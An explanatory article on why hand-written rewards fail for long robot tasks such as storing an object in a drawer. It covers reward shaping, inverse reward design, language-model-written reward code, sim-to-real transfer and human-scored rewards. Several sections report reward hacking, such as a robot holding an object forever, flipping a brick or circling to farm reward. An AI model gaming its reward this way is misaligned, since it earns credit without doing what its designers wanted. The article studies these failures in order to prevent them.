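# Why hand-specified rewards fail in long real-world robot tasks, and what learned visual rewards are meant to fix

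## What a reward must do in a long robot task

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot attempts a task many times and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It changes its policy to collect more reward. The policy is a program (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions, such as moving the hand two centimetres to the left or closing the gripper.

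The rules of chess or a video game supply the reward, but household tasks have no such rules. Someone who wants a robot to fold a shirt or put a cup away in a drawer has to decide what earns reward and then compute it repeatedly from camera images. Roy points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that many researchers never face this problem because they work on benchmarks with a predefined reward. In a real application, the choice of reward can determine whether the project works at all.

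### The training loop

Training repeats a loop in which the policy receives an observation and outputs an action, the robot carries out the action, and the policy receives a reward and the next observation. After a batch of recorded attempts, called rollouts, a learning algorithm updates the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In *RoboLongR*, a method for training robots on tasks with several stages, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this loop ten times a second on a real robot arm. They limited each attempt to 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

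A robot receives a dense reward at every or nearly every step. It receives a terminal reward, which many papers call sparse, only at the end of the attempt, based on whether the attempt succeeded.

Training maximises the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt. If an attempt has three steps with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, its return is 1.7. Because only the sum counts, an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one. Pulling a drawer handle doesn't store an object, for example, but the robot has to open the drawer before it can put anything inside.

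Most algorithms also discount, meaning that they count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the three rewards above come to 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.46. By Roy's rule of thumb, a discounted return reaches about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Chen and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so their return reaches about 100 steps ahead, or ten seconds of robot time. With that γ, a reward of 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the return from the first step, so a reward at the end of a long task has almost no effect on the return at the start. Some researchers leave out discounting for robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add up the rewards without discounting in *π*0.6*, a system that folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso.

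Nobody knows the return of an attempt until it is over. A value function predicts the total reward still to come from the current situation if the robot keeps following its current policy. Suppose the only reward is 1 for success, with no discounting. If a robot holding a cup above an open drawer goes on to succeed six times in ten, the value of that situation is 0.6. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the same laundry-folding system, compares this to chess, where the value of a position would be the chance of winning from it.

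The advantage of an action is how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted. For a single step, it can be estimated as the reward received, plus the (discounted) value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. Ignoring discounting and assuming the step earns no reward, if the robot lowers the cup into the drawer and the value rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the advantage is +0.3. If the cup slips and the value falls to 0.2, the advantage is −0.4. The update then makes the lowering more likely and the grip that let the cup slip less likely.

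Identifying which action caused a failure matters most when the mistake happens long before the failure appears. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handle with the coffee basket) at the wrong angle and fails only later, when it tries to lock the portafilter in place. An accurate value function drops at the grasp, so the grasp receives the negative advantage. The insertion isn't penalized, since it was perhaps as good as it could have been after that grasp.

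### Why copying people is not enough

Rewards are hard to supply, and much of robot learning does without them. In behaviour cloning, for example, a person records a set of demonstrations of the task, usually by steering the robot. Each demonstration is a series of observations paired with the person's actions. Training then adjusts the policy to make those actions as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log π(a | o), where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action a after observation o.

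Imitation learning is attractive because reward design is difficult and trial and error on a physical machine can be expensive or dangerous. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces imitation with both points, and *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on a software library for robot learning, makes much the same case. Demonstrations also convey things that hardly anyone could write down, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

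The classic problem with cloned policies is compounding error. Like any learned model, a cloned policy makes small mistakes, such as placing the gripper slightly off or nudging the cup. The scene then looks a little different from anything in the demonstrations, so the next action is a little worse, and the robot drifts into situations the demonstrator never encountered. The practical result, according to Physical Intelligence, is that getting a robot to succeed half of the time is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

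*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the drift can grow exponentially with the number of steps for a robot-like system. Earlier theory had shown that when actions are discrete, like moves on a chess board, the error grows at most polynomially. For example, an error of one millimetre that grows by a twentieth of a millimetre per step reaches six millimetres after 100 steps. If it grows by 5% per step instead, it reaches 13 centimetres.

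The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own world but would destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations to show which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that does imitate the expert destabilises one of the two worlds.

Simchowitz and colleagues deliberately constructed this worst case, and they also found ways around it. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) did much better, as did policies that generate actions by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Plain cloning is also safe if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Physical AI* likewise attributes the failures of imitation to causes such as thin data and a mismatch between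 training and use, rather than to copying itself. So compounding error is a reason to expect trouble in long tasks, but it doesn't prove that cloning must fail in any given one.

The other limit, which is harder to engineer away, is that a policy trained by imitation is at best as good as its demonstrations, in speed as well as reliability, as Amin and colleagues note. A robot can't get past them by copying its own practice, because it would learn its mistakes along with its successes. A person can take over when something goes wrong, which helps with gross errors, but they have to step in at the right moment and correct the robot well. To learn from its own rollouts, the robot needs a way to tell the good parts from the bad, which a reward provides. With a reward, the designer also needs to know less, since, as Roy observes, they only have to be able to rate a solution, not produce one.

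Chen and colleagues trained policies to copy 20 demonstrations for each of 18 long tasks in simulation, and the policies succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on average. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward then raised the average to 31.8%. The tasks are hard enough that about two-thirds of attempts still failed, but practice with a reward added skill that the policies had not gained from copying the demonstrations.

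### Storing an object in a drawer

One of those 18 tasks is to put an item in a drawer. The robot must open the drawer, place the object inside and close the drawer, in that order. Chen and colleagues ran a version of the task on a real arm and counted an attempt as a success only if the object was inside the fully closed drawer. In simulation, cloning alone succeeded in 14% of attempts, and training with the learned reward raised this to 49.3%.

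Putting an object in a drawer is easy for a person, but it has most of what makes long-horizon tasks difficult for a robot. A long-horizon task has several dependent stages and lasts hundreds or thousands of control steps. Success is rare at first because the robot must get every stage right. If a policy completes each of three stages 80% of the time, and the stages fail independently, it completes the whole task 51% of the time. With eight stages, roughly the number needed to make an espresso, the figure is 17%. The stages also depend on one another. If the robot opens the drawer only halfway, that stage looks like a success until the object doesn't fit.

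A simulator stores the exact positions of the drawer and the object, so a program can look them up. Chen and colleagues' real arm instead had two colour cameras and readings from its own joints. The gripper may block the cameras' view of the object just when it matters whether the fingers have closed on it. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of learned rewards, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the relevant quantities in real settings are usually noisy or incomplete, and often unavailable. Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the policy can observe the full state of the world. Amin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a camera observation generally doesn't capture the full state, but they keep the assumption, as is common in the field.

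Soft materials make rewards harder to specify. A drawer's state can be described by how far out it is, but a crumpled shirt has no such short description, and different fabrics move differently. Flattened cardboard boxes stick together, so the robot picks up two and has to put one back. The tasks can also be long. Amin and colleagues allow 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a box, which is up to 30,000 steps when the arms are controlled 50 times a second.

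For the drawer, a useful reward would have to recognise at least the following:

- whether the drawer is open far enough to take the object, as opposed to the hand merely touching the handle;
- whether the gripper is really holding the object (missed grasps and early releases are among the typical failures that Chen and colleagues report);
- whether the object has come to rest inside the drawer, and not on its edge or on the floor beside it;
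- whether the object is in there when the drawer closes, since a closed drawer looks the same from outside with or without it;
- lost ground, as when the robot drops the object or pushes the drawer shut too soon, and also recovery, because a robot that fumbles and then puts things right has still done the task.

It would have to do all this for objects in different places, and under whatever light the room has that day.

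### What the designer wants and what the reward pays for

No reward that anyone can supply in practice will get every item on that list right every time. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief on how people convey goals to machine learning systems, distinguishes three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer puts into the system (here, the reward), and the revealed specification is what the system does. In the brief's example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything, but may give it a formula that penalizes slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place.

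In the drawer task, the designer wants the object put away. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the drawer is closed at the end of the attempt. Every successful attempt ends that way, but the drawer also starts out closed, so a policy that never moves the arm gets full reward every time. A slightly better reward would also require the drawer to have been open at some point, but a policy could still get full reward by opening and closing the drawer without putting the object in.

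Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. Because the reward is high, further training reinforces the behaviour, unlike an ordinary failure. If a robot drops a cup, for example, a sound reward will be low, and further training will discourage dropping.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, another name for the same problem, place the fault in the task description, not in the learning algorithm, which does what it was designed to do. They add that a stronger algorithm may find a loophole in a slightly wrong reward that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that has worked for years can fail when the algorithm improves. Roy explains that such loopholes are easy to leave open because designers check the reward against the situations they think of, and a robot that explores will sooner or later reach others. Patching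 the reward afterwards is also difficult, because rewards add up over time and compete with one another, which makes the effect of a new term hard to foresee.

The designer of the drawer robot has four ways to supply the reward. An engineer can write it as a formula over quantities that sensors measure. People can score the robot's camera images. The robot can receive only a terminal reward, which is simple to supply but gives it no sign along the way of whether it is getting closer. Or a reward model, a network trained on video, can estimate from the robot's camera images how much of the task is done and give a progress score between 0 and 1.

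## Writing the reward as a formula

Researchers who train robots in simulators usually write the reward as a short piece of code that reads the positions of the robot and the objects and returns a number. This code takes little compute to run and is easy to read, and a designer who dislikes the robot's behaviour can look for the line that caused it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such code with learned reward models, which take a lot of compute to run in thousands of simulated scenes at once and are hard to correct when a policy misbehaves.

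### A formula for the drawer task

The designer first chooses the quantities that matter and finds a way to measure each one. For the drawer, these might be how far the drawer is open, how high the object is above the table, whether the gripper is touching the object and whether the object is inside the drawer. The designer then writes a term for each stage of the task and gives it a weight, which sets how much the term counts toward the total reward. Finally, the designer repeatedly trains a policy, watches what it does and revises the formula.

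Suppose an attempt lasts up to 500 steps, with no discounting, and the reward at each step is

r = 0.1 × open + 0.2 × held + 0.3 × inside + 100 × stored

Each word is 1 if it is true at that step and 0 if it isn't. "Open" means the drawer is open by at least 20 cm, "held" means the gripper is holding the object off the table, and "inside" means the object is in the drawer. "Stored" becomes true when the drawer closes with the object inside, which ends the attempt.

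A robot that does the task properly might have the drawer open by step 100, the object in its gripper by step 200, the object in the drawer by step 300 and the drawer closed by step 400. It collects 30 for the open drawer, 20 for holding the object, 30 for having the object inside and 100 for finishing, or 180 in total. A robot that opens the drawer, picks up the object and then holds it in the air until time runs out collects 40 for the open drawer and 60 for holding the object, or 100 in total, so the formula so far ranks the two behaviours correctly.

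Early in training, though, the policy hardly ever grasps anything. To encourage grasping, the designer raises the weight on holding from 0.2 to 1.

| Behaviour | Return with holding weight 0.2 | Return with holding weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the object and closes the drawer | 180 | 260 |
| Puts the object in but leaves the drawer open | 120 | 200 |
| Holds the object in the air until the end | 100 | 340 |

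Now the robot gets the highest return by never putting the object down. It holds the object for 200 more steps than it would if it finished the task, while finishing adds only 120 from the other terms, so this happens with any holding weight above 0.6. The training curve would not reveal the problem, because the return climbs and the robot becomes very good at grasping.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem for a robot riding a bicycle to a distant goal. If the robot earns a small reward for balancing at every step, those rewards can add up to more than the reward for arriving. Scaling the terms carefully could fix this, but according to the slides, that is tricky in practice.

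### Measuring the quantities

The formula needs these quantities at every step. Besides object positions, a simulator provides contact forces and the robot's exact state, which *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of Stanford course notes, calls "privileged quantities". A real arm can compute its gripper's position from its joint angles, but not the position of the drawer or the object.

A formula can work on real robots when the task involves few quantities and the scene stays the same. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which real arms learned to pull a door open with a hook. The reward had one term for the distance from the hook to the handle and another for how far the door was from the desired angle. Two robots sharing their experience learned the task in about two hours. But the arm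 and door had the same starting positions every time, and the robot didn't have to pick anything up.

For the drawer, an engineer could fit a position sensor to the runner, stick a printed marker on the cup for a camera to track, and put pressure pads in the robot's fingertips. The formula would then work on that workbench. In the next kitchen, the drawer and cup don't have the sensor and marker, so someone must install and calibrate everything again before the robot can practise there. Even on the original workbench, the camera loses sight of the marker when the drawer closes, which is when the largest reward is due.

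The engineer could instead use a vision program that estimates the object's position from ordinary images. This removes the need for the hardware, but the program's mistakes become errors in the reward. If the program sometimes estimates the object's position as three centimetres too high when the gripper covers part of it, the robot can earn the holding reward by hovering over an object that is still on the table. Training then reinforces the hovering, which tends to make such mistakes more frequent.

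### Terms that stand in for the goal

Even with perfect measurements, a reward can still be wrong because most of its terms are proxies, measurable quantities that usually accompany what the designer wants. For example, a reward might use an object's height as a sign that the gripper is holding it.

Popov and colleagues documented what proxies can do in a simulation where the program knew every position exactly. A robot arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Their most complete reward combined these terms:

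| Situation | Reward at that step |
|---|---|
| Fingers getting closer to the first brick | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingertips around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick getting closer to the stacking position | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The robot learned to stack only when the reward included all the intermediate terms. With a reward for stacking alone, it made no progress on the full task. Adding a reward for grasping taught it to grasp, but slowly, and adding another for reaching the brick sped this up without getting it past the grasp. Popov and colleagues also started some training attempts partway through the task, and in a final test the resulting policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

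On the way to that reward, they ran into three failures that they hadn't expected:

- The reaching and grasping terms produced a grip that was firm enough to lift the brick but unsuitable for stacking it.
- The robot held the brick and refused to stack it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The drawer robot in the example above has the same incentive.
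- The robot flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The grasping term measured the wrong point on the brick, and flipping it was enough to earn the reward.

All three problems came from terms that look sensible as written, and the researchers found them by watching the robot. The unsuitable grip is the hardest to prevent with a formula because the grasping term correctly rewarded the grasp itself. Whoever wrote it would have needed to know in advance which grips make stacking possible later.

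### Revising by trial and error

Designers usually respond to such a failure by changing a term or a weight and training again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then studied how well this method works.

They chose a task called Hungry Thirsty, which takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward for this task consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

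Thirty people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They received $40, plus another $10 for the ten best results. To test each submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for it and checked whether that policy did as well on the real goal as the ideal policy. Of the rewards, 83% passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that scored the wrong behaviour highest in at least one layout.

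One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst was better than satisfying hunger. The participant therefore set a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Because rewards add up over time, the best policy under the finished reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Of all participants, 83% ranked situations by how good they were in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

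Trial and error also fits the reward to the designer's training set-up. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the real goal. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm mostly had a similar effect. Of the 22 participants whose rewards could be compared, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

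The drawer formula has the same weakness. With its original weights and no discounting, storing the object gives a much higher return than holding it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return just after the robot picks up the object is about 3.0 either way, and the two options differ by less than 0.0001.

A one-hour session on a toy problem doesn't measure how professional robot engineers perform, since they have weeks and can watch the robot. But the toy problem was also much easier than theirs, with four numbers to set and no sensors. The available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger, so participants didn't need to design anything, but 97% of them added something to that reward.

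### Bonuses that can't change the best policy

Some additions to a reward are provably harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for each step from a situation s to the next situation s′ a bonus of

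F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that every policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the other way round. For a bonus of any other form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Without discounting, a step from potential 3 to potential 6 pays 3, and the step back costs 3. Over a whole attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

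γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, the total bonus is −Φ(first situation), whatever the robot did in between, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

The theorem explains a well-known failure, which Klassen (2016) illustrates with numbers in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper. A bicycle receives a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal but subtracts nothing for moves away from it. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so every round trip earns 1 and the bicycle does best by circling forever. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported this behaviour in 1998, when their bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the designer instead uses a potential that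 rises by 3 at each position closer to the goal, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

A potential also fixes the drawer formula. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 10 once the drawer is open, 20 when the gripper also holds the object and 30 when the object is inside. Grasping the object adds 10 once, dropping it subtracts 10, and holding it for 300 steps adds nothing. The bonuses cancel over a whole attempt, so the robot that stores the object ends up with 100 and the one that holds it ends up with 0. These totals would be the same even if the potential for holding were 1,000.

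Someone still has to supply the potential. The theorem guarantees that a bad potential won't change the best policy, but it doesn't limit how long training takes to find that policy. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which would make learning easy. A designer who had this function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess at it. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential estimated the remaining steps from the number of flags already collected. The same method for a drawer task with four stages and 400 steps gives potentials of −350, −250, −150 and −50 as the robot completes one stage after another.

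To use those numbers, a program has to determine how many stages the robot has completed, so the measurement problem remains. A progress score learned from video is one possible way to do this. The theorem also holds when the underlying reward is wrong, so a robot rewarded for a closed drawer still does best by leaving it shut.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the designer has probably made a mistake in the reward. Their robot treats the formula as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

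In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, where it works. The robot then encounters lava. She never thought about lava, so the formula contains no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the formula literally drives straight through.

The alternative is to ask which rewards the engineer could have meant. Call the weights she wrote w̃ and a candidate for the weights she intended w. The probability of the candidate is

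P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ records what the robot encounters when it follows the written reward on the training maps, such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass. The product w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. P(w) is the prior probability of w, β is the engineer's assumed skill, and Z(w) is a normalising term. The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. Two candidates that differ only in their weight on lava therefore fit the evidence equally well, and the robot's probabilities over w reflect this uncertainty about whether lava is bad.

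The robot then plans for the worst plausible case. Suppose that each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct route takes 10 steps and crosses two cells of lava, and the detour takes 14 steps and avoids the lava. If lava is harmless, the direct route scores −10 and the detour scores −14. If each lava cell subtracts another 50, the direct route scores −110 and the detour still scores −14. The detour has the better worst case, so the robot takes it.

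In simulated tests on maps where 5% of the cells were lava, this method kept the robot off the lava far better than following the reward literally did. It worked even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers describing each cell. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. That set-up is closer to a camera-based reward for the drawer.

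Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss other limits of the method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that would be beneficial. The inference requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, and their version handles only rewards that are weighted sums of given features. If no feature distinguishes a cup standing in the drawer from one balanced on its edge, no choice of weights can make the reward distinguish them.

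Later work used the same inference to make rewards easier to revise. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, observed that when one reward has to work in several environments, tuning it to fix the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. They let people write a separate reward for each environment and had a program infer a common one. In user studies with a grid world and a simulated planning task for a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time than writing a single reward. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments. In He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program searches for environments where the current reward is most likely to be wrong and shows them to the designer before the robot encounters them. In a simplified driving task, this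 improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly. Both methods save the designer work, but they still need features that a program can compute, and He and Dragan's search also needs a simulator.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write rewards and do much of the revising. The best-known early system was Eureka, from 2023. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a language model writes several candidate rewards as code, a simulator trains a policy on each, and the model rewrites the best candidate using statistics for its terms. On standard tasks, such rewards matched or beat those of human experts. But the model received only numbers, so it couldn't distinguish a robot that pushed a box to the target from one that threw it there.

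Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, adds video feedback. GPT-5, which can process images, splits the written instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. It then uses recordings of the trained policies to score each subtask from 0 to 1, identify what went wrong and revise the code. The process runs for five rounds in total.

In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Within two rounds it succeeded every time, but it pushed by leaning its chest against the package. The agent writing the reward detected that the hands were barely touching the package. It changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the left-hand and right-hand contact values, so that pushing with the chest or with one hand earned nothing. The alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour follows the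 instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. On the same task, Eureka scored 0.28 and the benchmark's hand-written reward scored 0.08.

Lee and colleagues compared the three kinds of reward on 12 short tabletop tasks and 4 longer humanoid tasks, all in simulation:

| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
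| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The simulator checked whether each policy succeeded, while GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored alignment from five videos of each policy. The two models may miss the same errors, so the alignment gains are less certain than the success rates. Still, the results are strong evidence that people no longer need to write the reward code, and that watching the robot matters more than reading statistics. Adding video analysis raised success from 0.55 to 0.83 in tests on two of the tasks.

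The terms of a reward formula can still conflict, even when a better author writes it. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball kept discouraging the robot from trying to throw it.

More importantly for a real robot, the code relies on the same privileged quantities as code written by a person. The revised package reward uses the contact on each hand and the box's speed and rotation, all of which come from the simulator. The search also takes 400 million steps of practice for one humanoid task, from five rounds of eight candidates at 10 million steps each. A real robot taking ten steps a second would need well over a year of uninterrupted work to complete that many.

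### Moving the training into simulation

If the formula needs a simulator, one solution is to do all the reinforcement learning there and put only the finished policy on the robot. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder (2026) expects this approach to win. Vedder argues that copying demonstrations won't make robots reliable enough and that people can't keep correcting them on every new task. Vedder's proposed remedy is "real to (traditional) sim to real", in which researchers reproduce a real scene in a conventional simulator, train the policy there by trial and error, and then transfer it to the real robot.

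Simulation solves much of the measurement problem. The robot needs a reward only while it is training, so nobody has to put a sensor on the real kitchen drawer. The policy can't use the simulator's privileged quantities, though, because on the real robot it has to work from cameras and joint sensors. A common solution, covered in Stanford's lecture on the subject (2026), is to train a teacher policy with access to everything in the simulator, then train a student to imitate it using only what the real robot can sense.

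Someone has to build the drawer in the simulator, including its size, weight, runner friction and the objects that might go into it. That work is getting easier. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), by the company World Labs, describes tools that turn real robots and rooms into simulations. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses a project by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and collaborators in which coding agents set up the simulated scene and write the reward, for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei objects that the robot then learns to exploit the simulator's assumptions, while real motors have slack and real sensors have noise. The simulator's reward is also still a formula, so it can contain the same bad weights and proxies.

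How well a policy trained in simulation transfers to a real robot depends on the task, and walking transfers well. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) writes that the company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and, by its own account, moved the policy to the real robot "with no tweaks or changes". He adds that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, the robotics entrepreneur Nikita Rudin gives cameras as one reason, because visual input adds noise that makes the transfer considerably harder.

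Contact is another difficulty. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, reports on a gripper that learned to pick up objects in simulation under deliberately varied conditions. When the real table was 6 mm higher than expected, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A flexible gripper running the same policy raised the lifts to 63.3% and cut the stops to 16.7%. A few millimetres made a large difference even in a simple lift, and the flexible gripper recovered only part of the loss. Putting an object in a drawer involves several such contacts in a row, and folding a shirt would also require a simulator that models cloth accurately.

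For rigid objects and well-understood contacts, training in simulation is a serious alternative to measuring everything on the real robot. But it provides no reward for what happens after the transfer. If a drawer in a particular kitchen sticks and the robot keeps failing there, it can improve by practising on that drawer only if it has a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones in the camera images, which a person can usually do at a glance.

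## Having people score the robot's camera images

A person watching a robot put a cup in a drawer can judge the attempt without sensors or a simulator, so human scores avoid the problem of measuring a formula's inputs on a real robot. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and people can't score every image from hours of practice. Most methods therefore have people score some of the robot's behaviour and train a network to predict their scores for the rest.

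### Approving or disapproving while the robot acts

Knox and Stone's TAMER (2009) learns from a trainer who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval live. According to the review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), TAMER records the feedback H as 1, 0 or −1 and fits a function ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in situation s, by reducing the error H − ĥ(s, a). The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Because people react a little late, TAMER also has to match each signal to the earlier behaviour that prompted it.

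Choosing actions this way ignores future rewards, which would normally be a mistake, but it can work here because trainers already consider the future when they give feedback. For example, they approve when the robot pulls the drawer handle because they know that the cup has to go inside. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) makes this argument, but adds that people get tired of giving feedback and judge imperfectly. A later variant in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) accounts for future rewards by learning a value function from the predicted feedback.

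*Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the idea to the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score. But a robot may need hours of practice, and the trainer has to keep watching until the predictions are good enough to replace the trainer's feedback.

### Drawing a curve over a video

People can also score recordings after the robot has finished. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes reward sketching, in which a person moves through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot is to finishing. A green band at the top marks success. For the drawer, the curve might rise to 0.3 when the drawer opens and 0.6 when the robot lifts the cup, then fall back to 0.3 if the robot drops it. One person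 could label hundreds of images a minute.

People agreed on which moments of a video were better, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the network mainly on the order of the scores. If the curve put one image more than 0.2 above another from the same video, the network was trained to score it at least 0.1 higher. A second loss term pushed the scores of successful images above 0.9 and those of the others below 0.7.

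The network could then score old recordings for a new task. For stacking a green object on a red one, people sketched scores for 1,201 attempts, equal to about 3% of the 37,900 stored attempts in that dataset. A policy trained only on stored data stacked familiar blocks in 60% of test attempts and unfamiliar objects in 40%, with ten starting positions for each. Another policy lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 attempts.

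Early versions of the reward gave high scores to some undesired behaviour, and the policies learned to exploit these errors, which Cabi and colleagues call "delusions". Someone then sketched reward curves for those attempts, and the team retrained the reward and the policy, typically two or three times per task. Curves are also hard to draw when speed matters or the motion repeats, as in walking.

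### Marking images as success or failure

The simplest label records whether an image shows the finished task. A success classifier is a network trained on such labels to output the probability p that an image shows success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used log p as the reward, which is 0 when p is 1 and about −4.6 when p is 0.01. This can guide the robot a little, because p often rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal. Other systems give a reward of 1 when p passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

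Classifiers of this kind have worked well on real robots in fixed workspaces. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, used them to train policies for pushing a cable into a clip and moving an object between two bins. Starting from 20 demonstrations, the policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task. Training took 31 minutes for the cable task and 105 minutes for the two bin policies, one for each direction.

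*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the follow-up system, HIL-SERL. For each task, a person steered the robot to collect about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images for training a classifier, which usually took five minutes. The researchers added more examples if the classifier made mistakes, and its accuracy generally exceeded 95%. The resulting policies succeeded in every test attempt at tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, compared with an average success rate of 49.7% for behaviour cloning. People also corrected the robot during most of this training, so the results aren't due to the classifier alone.

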